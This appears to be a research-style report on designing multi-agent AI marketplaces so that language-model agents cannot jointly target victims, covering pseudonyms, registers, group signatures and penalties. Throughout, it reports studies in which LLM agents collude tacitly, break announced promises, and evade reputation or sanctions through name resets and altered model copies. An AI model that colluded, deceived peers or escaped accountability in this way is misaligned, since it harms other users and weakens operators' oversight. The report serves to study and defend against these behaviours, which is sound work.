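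If agents need a log for some other purpose, the operator can publish it late. Suppose that the three allies cannot tell who has cheated until the log appears T rounds after the event. A cheat then earns 5 units for T rounds before the punishment starts, and loyalty pays only if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵀ) + δᵀ, which simplifies to δᵀ ≥ 1/2.

With a delay of ten rounds, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.93. But agents that trade once a minute and expect to play for a day have a δ of about 0.9993. Raising the threshold above that would take a delay of roughly 1,000 rounds, or nearly 17 hours. A delay also has no effect if the injured ally can see at once who attacked it.

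The operator can instead publish only totals, such as the number of attacks in the past hour. As with contributions to a common pot, this works only if there are more than two agents, because one of two agents could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. According to *Information exchange in cartels*, this is why Japan's competition authority did not let the two titanium sponge producers exchange even aggregate figures.

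### How hidden information can help an alliance

So far, less information has mostly meant weaker alliances. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that it can also make them stronger, because members can use information to work out when cheating would be most profitable.

To illustrate this with the three allies, suppose the gain from cheating now depends on how much stock the betrayed ally holds. A cheat takes 7 units if the stock is large and 3 if it is small. Each is equally likely in every round, so the average gain is still 5.

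If allies can see one another's stock, one that plans to cheat waits for a round in which it can take 7. By the earlier formula, the alliance then holds only if the discount factor δ is at least (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or 2/3. If stocks are hidden, a cheat can expect only the average of 5, and the threshold falls to 1/2. So if δ is 0.6, the operator keeps the alliance from collapsing by hiding stocks.

Sugaya and Wolitzky model a cartel of firms that each have a home market and agree to stay out of the others'. More information can help the members detect cheating and set the right prices, but it also helps them choose the best moment to cheat. Only this last effect remains if each firm always notices an intruder in its home market, needs no outside information to price well there, and knows everyone's costs. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under these conditions, better information about rivals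 never makes the cartel easier to sustain and can make it harder.

The result depends on cheating being easy to detect without the extra information. This suggests that designers should hide who attacked whom before they hide how much each agent owns. Hiding attackers' identities makes betrayal hard to punish, so it should weaken an alliance, while hiding only balances removes the temptation to betray and leaves punishment in place. An operator that hides balances to protect the poorest seller, as recommended earlier, should therefore hide attackers' identities too.

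Hiding only some information from agents may be worse than hiding all of it or none. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single setting controls both how often firms detect intruders and how much they know about each other's demand. Collusion is equally hard to sustain with no information and with full information, and easier at every setting in between.

Hiding the past can help colluders even if market conditions never change. In another example, one firm needs to alternate between low and high prices, and a rival that knew when the high price was coming would invade its market. If the rival can't tell whether high prices fall in odd or even rounds, it sees only a 50% chance of a high price in any given round and stays out. The example proves little more than that the effect is possible, because it requires a go-between to coordinate the firms and the proof covers only discount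 factors between 0.148 and 0.149.

Some real cartels chose to let their members see only total sales. Members of an isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator, and each secretly typed in its own sales to get the total. A copper plumbing tube cartel shared each firm's figures at first, but from 1998 it used a statistics bureau that returned only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky concede that firms may simply have been more willing to report their sales if nobody else could see them. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals had also divided up the market, as the theory predicts, compared with ten of 20 others, but the difference is not statistically significant.

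*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) studies a bidding ring that chose each auction's winner in advance. When the ring worried about cheating, it kept the winner's bid secret from the members meant to lose. They could no longer be sure of undercutting it, so cheating became less attractive. In a model fitted to the ring's bids, varying the winning bid at random and hiding it raised profits by about 56 per cent.

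A go-between that edits information can do this deliberately. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, ask what a pricing algorithm should disclose to competing firms in order to maximise their joint profit. The best policy is "upper censorship", which reveals low values of demand or cost and lumps the high ones together. An operator that reports small balances exactly and every large one as "over $10,000" would follow the same pattern by accident.

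### Summaries without names

Many agent systems already summarise old conversations to save space, and the operator could have the summariser leave out names. An agent might then remember that "one supplier delivered late twice" without being able to recognise that supplier later. The summary would keep general lessons that a full reset would erase.

The best evidence for summaries comes from *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of presenting past rounds to sellers. Sellers that read raw histories, including their rivals' prices, kept prices high even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices moved close to the competitive level when sellers instead read summaries of their own results and updated their prices only every 25 or 50 rounds.

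Bichler and colleagues separated these differences by starting from the sellers with raw histories and changing one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing raw histories with summaries lowered prices most. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The sellers' written plans fit the same explanation, as sellers discussed the rival in at least 96 per cent of cases with raw histories and visible prices, and in at most 6 per cent with summaries and hidden prices.

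Summaries helped less when only one seller had them. A seller with the full history could set a high price, and its rival would learn from its own sales to charge slightly less, which kept both prices above cost. Similarly, if one attacker in a market keeps a complete record, the others may be able to follow its lead without remembering anything themselves.

Even without names, a description such as "the seller that lost half its stock on Tuesday" can identify a seller, and a shared summary gives every agent the same description. Each agent should therefore have a separate summary based on its own experience, without dates or exact amounts. If an agent uses retrieved memory, where software searches a large archive and shows it only the relevant entries, a search for the seller currently on offer could return every old complaint about that seller, however short the agent's window is.

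Nobody has tested these ideas on targeting. Cahyono's agents kept full transcripts, and Liu and colleagues leave summaries and retrieval to future work. Ellawela's agents used summaries that included names. None of these experiments let several agents choose one victim and profit from its loss.

Abbink and Doğan's mobbing game could fill the gap. A researcher could save games in which three agents have settled on a victim, then resume each game once under each of five memory conditions: full memory, a short window, a summary with names, a summary without names, and retrieval. Each version should be run once with the victim's losses visible and once with them hidden, since visible losses could replace the missing memory. By the earlier estimate, about 14 saved games would be enough to detect a fall of 0.10 in the coordination index between two versions.

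## Keep agents accountable when their peers cannot identify them

Reassigning pseudonyms each round makes it hard for attackers to find the same victim again, but it also makes it hard for the victim to identify them. For example, a seller might lose most of its stock to three buyers it knows only as K7, R2 and T5, and by the next round those names belong to other agents.

Permanent identifiers create the same conflict. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they would let operators act against the agent causing harm, but could also let attackers target particular agents and their users. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) says that agents may need to see one another's identifiers before anyone can spot the risks that arise between them.

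The usual solution is for the operator to keep a lasting identity for each agent but show its peers only a temporary name. The FCC did this in its 2008 auction, when only it knew who had bid. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for model provenance. Agents would see only what their peers can do, while the coordinating software would keep the provider's identity for debugging and accountability.

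### What the operator records

The first record is a register that links each agent to its owner, the person or firm legally responsible for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a national system that China planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once to a Ministry of Public Security service, in part through a face check. They then register each agent's public key with the State Information Center, a separate government body. The agent signs its actions with the matching private key and carries a credential showing that a verified person is behind it, without revealing who.

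The second record is a log of which agent had which name. If each agent in a pool of 40 sees a different set of pseudonyms for the others, one round uses 40 × 39 = 1,560 names, or about 2.2 million a day at one round a minute. The operator can instead store each round's random seed, the number from which its program generated the names, list orders and partners. Running the same program with the same seed and list of agents reproduces them all, so 1,440 seeds a day are enough. Anyone who steals a seed can do this too, so the operator has to protect the seeds as carefully as it would the names.

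Seeds also let an auditor check that the operator did not rig the draw. Before each round, the operator publishes a hash of the seed, a short code that commits it to that seed without revealing it. An auditor who later receives the seed can confirm that it produces the same code and the same draw. A dishonest operator could still try thousands of seeds and commit to the one whose draw it liked best. To prevent this, the rules can require the operator to combine the seed with a public random number generated only after the hash is published, such as a lottery result.

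The third record is the log of agents' choices, which the operator already needs in order to measure targeting. In the Chinese system, services that require accountability keep the credential presented with each call. The operator should tell agents how long it keeps its records. A victim's complaint will fail if the operator has already deleted them, but keeping them longer means a thief could obtain more data.

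### Escrowed pseudonyms and group signatures

With an escrowed pseudonym, a third party holds the link between the name and its owner and may reveal it only under stated conditions. In the Chinese system, two agencies each hold half of the link. The Ministry knows which person has which reference number, and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to each number. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority first orders the Center to hand over the agent's number, then orders the Ministry to name the person.

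A group signature does a similar job using cryptography. Every registered agent signs with its own secret key, but a single public key verifies all the signatures. A seller that receives a signed order can therefore tell that a registered agent sent it, but not which one. In the basic version, the seller also cannot tell whether three orders came from one agent or three. Only an "opener", who holds a special key, can identify the signer.

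The operator can split the opener's key among several holders so that none of them can misuse it alone. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt or hacked, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a genuine complaint arrives. If these chances are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Who must agree to open | An improper opening is possible | A proper opening fails |
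|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two holders | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five holders | 0.9% | 0.9% |

He and colleagues concede that dividing a key in this way resists abuse better than their two agencies do, because the agencies face legal limits, not technical ones. But they point out that a state would probably appoint all the key holders, who might then not be independent.

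### A complaint from report to identification

Suppose a marketplace shows each observer different pseudonyms for the same agents and changes them every round. The platform holds the logs, a separate registrar holds the owners' identities, and a complaints office decides when to ask for either. The seller's case could then proceed as follows.

1. The seller reports that in round 724, K7, R2 and T5 each reserved a third of its stock and cancelled just before the deadline. It attaches their signed orders.
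2. The office checks the signatures and asks the platform who had those names in the seller's view of round 724. The platform reruns the round's seed and finds that they were agents 118, 305 and 377.
3. The office examines what these agents did in other rounds. Over the past week, they cancelled on this seller 14 times and on the other seven sellers twice in total. Random cancellations would have hit each of the eight sellers about twice. The seller's product is unusual, so the agents could have recognised it under any name.
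4. The office now has grounds to ask the registrar who owns the three agents. One firm owns 118 and 305, and another owns 377.
5. The office hears both firms and decides that they broke the rules. It compensates the seller from deposits that the firms paid at registration, and tells the seller the outcome but not their names.

Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to file false reports against competitors, so the office asks for the owners' identities only after the log supports the complaint. Three attackers could also file complaints together against one victim. The office should therefore count several complaints from one owner as one, and never treat the number of complaints as proof.

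The seller has less power in the Chinese system. It cannot find out who harmed it and can get redress only through a legal process, which might cost more than a small loss is worth. He and colleagues defend this by arguing that if victims could identify owners privately, so could the companies that the system is meant to protect owners from. The Center can also use the reference number to block all of a person's agents without learning who the person is. A marketplace could similarly suspend an owner's agents without uncovering the owner's identity, but it would need an appeals process, which the Chinese system had not settled before its launch.

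### Offenders with new names and owners with many

A sanction has little effect if the offender can escape it by changing its name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all run by language models. One dishonest owner controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever buyers' votes pushed one of these sellers' reputations below 0.3, the owner dropped that seller's name and started a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

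When the owner controlled three of the 12 sellers, it took less than 5 per cent of revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the buyers' model. The buyers avoided much of the fraud, but they became warier and made about six bids a round instead of ten. Each setting had only three runs. The victims were whichever buyers believed the advertisements, so the experiment shows how names that are easy to create weaken reputation, but not how they affect targeting.

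To deter a barred agent from returning under a new name, the operator has to make starting over at least as great a loss as what the agent can gain before it is barred again. The operator could charge newcomers a fee or start them with a low reputation, but either would also burden honest newcomers. If the register links names to owners, the operator can bar the owner instead. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified legal entity for this reason.

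The register also helps against a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. The problem is already large. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The register lets the operator put one owner's agents in different groups when it draws partners.

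An owner can get around such limits by paying other people to register agents. He and colleagues expect this to happen, since every real-name system has produced a black market in verified accounts. Their system checks a person's identity only once, so one paid stand-in could register any number of agents, and tracing those agents would lead to the stand-in. A cap on agents per person would force the owner to recruit more stand-ins, any of whom might reveal who hired them.

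Markets without a register need another defence. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much trust each agent extends to another. If a buyer trusts one agent with up to $50 and that agent vouches for 1,000 false identities, the buyer can still lose only $50 through them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead rates sellers by tracing payments outward from providers that a buyer already trusts. The ratings were tested on 66 million real payments by agents, with simulated attackers, across 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method.

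Both defences require lasting relationships between identifiable agents, so they would not work if names changed every round. The operator could instead calculate the ratings privately and show each agent only a range, as with cash balances.

### Copies, altered agents and shared blame

Even an operator with a complete register has to decide what counts as the same agent. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who, after "Model A" is sanctioned, changes 1 per cent of its parameters and releases it as "Model A.1" to clear its record. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a model's digital fingerprint only a partial identifier, because all agents from the same release share it. The fingerprint also changes completely after the slightest alteration to the model, so A.1 would look unrelated to A.

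One solution is to record where each agent came from. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID of a copy or sub-agent would link to its ancestor, and the ID of a retrained model would link to the original. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But a user could break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

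Holding the owner responsible for every copy is simpler, since the actions of A and A.1 then count against the same account. The operator still needs to know which copy acted, because an outsider may have hijacked one without the owner's knowledge. In the Chinese system, sub-agents may share their parent's key, in which case a signature shows that the parent or one of its sub-agents acted, but not which one.

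Finding the owner also doesn't settle who was at fault. An agent may run on one firm's model, retrained by a second firm and instructed by a third, in a market whose rules rewarded the attack. Idowu and colleagues leave open which of them should answer for the harm. The operator should therefore record the model version, the deployer and the instructions at registration and after each change. The developer is the likelier cause if agents of one version attack the same victim under several owners, while the instructions are the likelier cause if only one owner's agents do.

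This assumes that one operator has all the records. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can keep the register itself, and a group can agree on who keeps it, but in an open environment a victim may have no one to ask.

### A biased or breached operator

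Hiding agents' identities from their peers gives the platform operator an advantage over them. A platform that runs its own agents in the market could tell those agents who is behind every name, or ignore complaints against them. Idowu and colleagues recommend that people who run agents should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or the triggers for sanctions. The complaints office and registrar should therefore be independent of the platform, and an outside auditor should be able to check the random matching draws.

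Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal the records linking IDs to users, and that an overreaching government could demand them. Splitting the records limits the damage from theft, since a thief who takes only the platform's log learns which agent acted but not who owns it. If the platform generates each seed just before the round, a stolen archive won't reveal future names, but it would still reveal past ones, including which agents had complained.

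Splitting records also makes their use harder to oversee. In the Chinese system, each agency can log its own half of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check whether the whole trace was proper. The person identified is not notified, and no technical safeguard stops the state from ordering both agencies to cooperate. All of this is acknowledged by He and colleagues, even though they helped build or run the system and the first author's company owns part of the venture that operates it. They suggest appointing an independent overseer and regularly publishing the number of traces. A private marketplace could adopt both measures.

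### From proposals to rules

In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted services to remain open to agents without IDs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it too early to tell whether ID schemes would work at scale.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project on the subject for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is a draft for comment, not a rule, and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

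China has moved faster, with a framework in May 2026 that includes a planned national platform to give agents digital IDs (City News Service, *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*). In July, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, reported seven guiding standards and the first 2,000 or so identity codes. Eleven government bodies issued rules in November that encourage using a blockchain-based identity system to verify agents. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*. Linking an agent to its owner through He and colleagues' system was still voluntary in July.

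These schemes make agents easier to trace, but a permanent code that every agent can see also gives them a shared label for each peer. Even the system by He and colleagues, which hides an agent's owner from other participants, gives each agent a public address that is the same everywhere. A marketplace can instead check the permanent code at registration and show peers only temporary names.

### Enforcing rules on identifiable agents

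A designer could also leave agents identifiable and punish those that break the rules. Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Hiding names and shuffling partners are forms of market design. The other four groups mostly depend on someone knowing who did what.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement in a market where two language-model firms each decided how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude without exchanging messages if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers rated this division from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) and compared firms under no rules, firms whose prompt forbade collusion, and firms subject to penalties. In the penalty condition, a program monitored the public market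 data and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could reduce their fines by competing again.

Each version had 90 runs, half with two copies of one model and half with models from two providers. The last two rows show averages of the published results for the three pairings of each kind.

| | No rules | Prompt forbidding collusion | Penalties |
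|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average rating, same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average rating, different providers | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The prompt did not reliably change collusion, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it. Penalties reduced the rating in all six pairings. Without penalties, firms using models from different providers colluded about as much as firms using the same model, so mixing models would not have replaced enforcement here.

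The penalties may have improved the ratings more than competition. The program checked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the rating measured both. Firms could therefore have reduced concentration and specialisation by spreading their output, without competing much harder. Their total profit fell by only 16 per cent, and fines may account for part of that. The firms also kept breaking the rules. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

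According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a penalty deters collusion only if pS is at least as large as the gain from colluding, where p is the chance that the program catches a firm and S is the firm's loss from the penalty. If an attack gains an agent 2 units and the operator catches one attack in four, the agent must lose at least 8 units when caught. But if the agent can abandon its name and buy a new one for 1 unit, it never loses more than 1, and no fine will deter it.

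Enforcement requires the operator, not peers, to identify offenders, so it can work alongside anonymity among agents. Anonymity may even help enforcement. Idowu and colleagues note that agents may punish an ally that confesses, which is harder if they cannot recognise it. The operator should send penalty notices privately, because agents may all shun an agent with a bad public record, as they did in Chen's experiments.

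Rules work best against acts the operator can define, such as reserving stock and cancelling at the last minute. They are less useful when three agents each undercut the same weak seller, because each may be competing fairly and a rule against undercutting would help keep prices high. The operator can still make it harder for all three to find that seller.

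## Weigh the loss of useful cooperation

Measures that make it harder for agents to single out a victim also make it harder for them to avoid a cheat. Suppose a seller ships faulty goods, one buyer warns the others, and they all stop buying from it. The operator's log would show several agents shutting out the same seller, and the coordination index would be as high as if they had targeted an honest seller. The two cases differ only in what the seller did beforehand. Pseudonyms, random matching, mixed models and short memories work the same way whatever the seller did, so they hinder justified boycotts as well as unjustified targeting.

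To cooperate, the buyers need the same things as a group of attackers. To return a favour, an agent has to recognise its partner and meet it again. To pass on a warning, it needs a name that the listener also knows. A boycott works only if the buyers remember the offence when the seller next offers a good price. Encouraging cooperation also helps both groups. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting language models to cooperate in *CoopEval* and warned that agents could also use such cooperation to collude at everyone else's expense.

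### The cost of distrusting newcomers

Self-interested agents can learn to help each other in two ways. In direct reciprocity, an agent helps a partner that has helped it before, so the two have to meet repeatedly. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps partners that have helped others, so even strangers can cooperate if each can see the other's reputation. Random matching undermines direct reciprocity but leaves reputations intact, while changing the agents' names undermines both kinds of reciprocity.

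Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled what happens when players can take a new name for free. Players meet in random pairs each round. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. A fixed share of players leaves after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name, and players occasionally make mistakes. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round.

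If new names are free, a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. The others then have to treat newcomers badly enough that starting over isn't worth it, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". In their examples from the early internet, new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and when two strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send theirs first.

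A market of 1,000 agents that replaces 100 of them each round shows what these dues cost. In some rounds, which a public random number selects, established agents cheat every newcomer they meet. An established agent that cheats another gains 1 unit. With probability 0.9 it is still in the market in the next round, now as a newcomer. If that is a round for collecting dues, being a newcomer costs it 1.9 units on average. It has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established agent and getting −1 instead of 1, and it gives up a 0.1 chance of taking an extra unit from a newcomer. If q is the share of rounds with dues, cheating doesn't pay when

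0.9 × 1.9 × q ≥ 1,

so q has to be at least 0.585.

In a round with dues, about 90 of the 100 newcomers meet an established agent. Each of them loses 2 units and the established agent gains 1, so the market loses 90 units. Averaged over all rounds, the loss is 0.585 × 90, or about 53 units, which is 5 per cent of what full cooperation would produce. With a turnover of α per round, this share is α/(2 − α). Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where players make occasional mistakes. If players instead trusted every newcomer until somebody defected, for example, the first mistake would end cooperation.

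Cooperation suffers more when the operator changes agents' names every round than when agents can change their own names. Every agent is then always a newcomer, so none can accept worse treatment once and be trusted afterwards. Friedman and Resnick cite a proof that cooperation disappears in the fully anonymous version of the game, under the same assumptions about population size and mistakes. With 10 per cent turnover, the best achievable result is therefore about 100 per cent of full cooperation with permanent names, 95 per cent with names that agents can change freely and zero with no lasting names.

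Giving each observer a different pseudonym for the same peer also prevents agents from pooling what they know about that peer. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites research by Hilbe and colleagues in which well-known rules for judging reputations became unstable once observers had different information.

### Cooperation among similar agents

Agents with no shared history may still cooperate if they know they make decisions in similar ways. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each program receives a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ, and it cooperates if that number is at or below its threshold. In one example, the measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each program earns 3 if both cooperate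 and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0.

If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.25, so that player's program defects half the time, but the other program responds to the gap by defecting a quarter of the time. The first player gains 0.5 units from its own defections and loses 0.75 from its partner's, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75. If the measure carries no information, this deterrent disappears and both programs defect. Hiding model provenance could therefore remove a reason to cooperate, and mixing models could weaken that reason by making the agents less alike.

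In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to such a signal by telling nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and most of these switched fully to cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at 100. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, and most markets have more than two.

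A mixture of models might not lose much of this cooperation. When Kundu and colleagues measured the similarity of five models from four developers, nearly all the scores were between 62 and 99 per cent. Scores were lower only for agreement on answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and models that saw those scores almost always defected. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more even when the score compared only random coin tosses, so a dishonest agent could exploit them with a made-up score.

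The choice of models may matter more than their variety. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that model families differed markedly in how much they cooperated in a repeated network game. Hiding model labels can even help. In the voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues, groups without labels agreed faster.

### How well reputation works for language models

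In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four arrangements that can sustain cooperation in theory. Repetition keeps the same players together. With reputation, players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent actions. In one version, they also see the actions of the people their partners played with before. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party that acts according to a published plan. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

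The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn most.

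| Arrangement | Average result | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners' own actions only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Replacing fixed partners with changing ones would therefore have removed much of these agents' cooperation, even when they could see every partner's recent record. The size of the loss is uncertain because the averages for repetition and for the simpler form of reputation each have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The loss is partly explained by the models' poor use of the records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and giving them information about more rounds or more agents made things worse.

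*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* reports a much better outcome. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini wrote assessments of one another, gossiped, and decided whom to keep as partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, 93 per cent of their choices were cooperative, compared with 9 per cent for agents without this reputation system. The figures were 85 and 19 per cent in an energy-saving scheme, and 98 and 17 per cent in an investment game. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points. Removing the assessments and keeping the gossip reduced it to between 26 and 46 per cent. If this holds elsewhere, an operator could restrict messages about third parties with little loss of cooperation, as long as agents can still remember how each partner treated them.

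These agents could drop a partner, whereas those in *CoopEval* had to play whomever they met. This may explain much of the difference, although the studies also used different models and some of the 20 agents had instructions to favour the common good. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones. This protected cooperators, but it would also have excluded an honest agent with an undeserved bad reputation.

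Zhu and colleagues tested that danger by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about the rest. On most of the eight models, the ordinary agents compared the complaints with their own experience and still earned more than the liars. Agents cooperated 60 to 100 per cent of the time with public gossip, depending on the model, and at most 36 per cent of the time without it.

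Reputation may improve some kinds of conduct and leave others unchanged. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini a game in which they could build industry, attack neighbours and use up a shared natural resource. Agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone. Even without permission to lie, they did not follow through on 44 per cent of their announcements. Showing them how truthful each neighbour had been did not change the overall rate of lying, but it reduced the number of agents that promised peace and then attacked. Such betrayals were never more than about 2 per cent of announcements.

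The same memory cut the share of games in which the agents exhausted the resource from 13 per cent to zero, but barely changed the number of attacks. Letting agents see their neighbours' holdings almost tripled attacks, but the agents preserved 22.6 per cent of the resource instead of 3.5 per cent. An operator that hid the holdings to prevent attacks would have lost most of that benefit.

Random mixing does not always reduce cooperation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a game in which players risk losing their savings if their group contributes too little. When players copied the highest earners within one fixed group, the strategy of contributing the least spread. In a larger, randomly mixed population, players who contributed exactly their fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. A likely reason is that a free-rider always keeps more than the others in its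 own group but can earn less than members of groups that meet their target.

### Contracts, deposits and scores without names

The contracts and mediators in *CoopEval* worked in single games between agents with no shared past, so they could restore some of the cooperation lost to anonymity. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. They then sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and neither needs to know who the other is.

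To enforce a contract, the operator must be able to observe the promised action and collect the payment. Less capable models may need simpler terms, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use a good mediator when one was available. Three attackers could also sign a contract to divide their gains. The operator should therefore enforce only standard contracts that any agent can use with any other, such as a delivery guarantee.

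Deposits can deter cheating where a contract would be too complicated. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees in open communities because someone has to decide when an agent has forfeited a deposit, but a marketplace operator can do this. Fees can also keep poor agents out when other agents are much richer. In the market with 10 per cent turnover, suppose money matters only a hundredth as much to rich agents as to poor ones. To stop a rich agent from cheating for 1 unit and re-entering, the fee has to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111 units. A poor agent expects to earn only about 10 units in its lifetime, so it would stay away. A refundable deposit is less of a burden, but the poor agent still has to raise the money up front.

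A rating can show an agent's record without its name, provided that it counts the right things. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) analyses a count of how often a player has defected. Two players cooperate if both counts are below a limit. They must defect against anyone over the limit, even though this raises their own counts. Each increase in the count must therefore reduce a player's later payoffs by more than the player would gain by cheating a cooperator, but by less than it would lose by cooperating with a defector. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier sections, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so no reduction can meet both conditions.

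A plain count works better when an agent gains little by cheating and loses a lot by being cheated. If a lone defector earned 4 and its partner lost 4, the gain would be 1 and the loss 5. Clark and colleagues' formula then allows up to about 71 per cent of players to cooperate, if they live long and make few errors. An operator can do better because it sees both sides of every meeting, so it can ignore an agent's refusal to cooperate with a known cheat. Permanent names also let players in Friedman and Resnick's model tell such refusals from cheating.

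Scores can also help attackers, because the lowest-rated seller is an obvious target. The operator can show scores in broad bands, as with cash balances, or hide them and suspend sellers that fall below a minimum. It should explain what each band means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good, and even then several models did worse than with written gossip.

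Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An issuer checks the person's identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature. This restores full cooperation in their model. An operator could attach the rating to the pseudonym but show other agents only the rating, so that the pseudonym doesn't become a common label.

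### Measuring harm and cooperation in the same units

To decide whether a measure is worthwhile, the operator can express both effects in money or completed tasks:

net benefit = (attacks prevented × loss per attack) − (deals lost × value per deal) − running costs.

Suppose a market has five joint attacks a day, each costing the victim $200, and 1,000 honest deals worth $10 each. The table uses invented figures to compare two measures and leaves out running costs.

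| Measure | Attacks a day | Deals a day | Harm prevented | Cooperation lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,000 | – | – | – |
| New names every round | 1 | 850 | $800 | $1,500 | −$700 |
| New names, with score bands and standard contracts | 2 | 970 | $600 | $300 | $300 |

New names alone prevent the most attacks but cost more than they save. They become the better choice only if each attack costs the victim more than $1,200.

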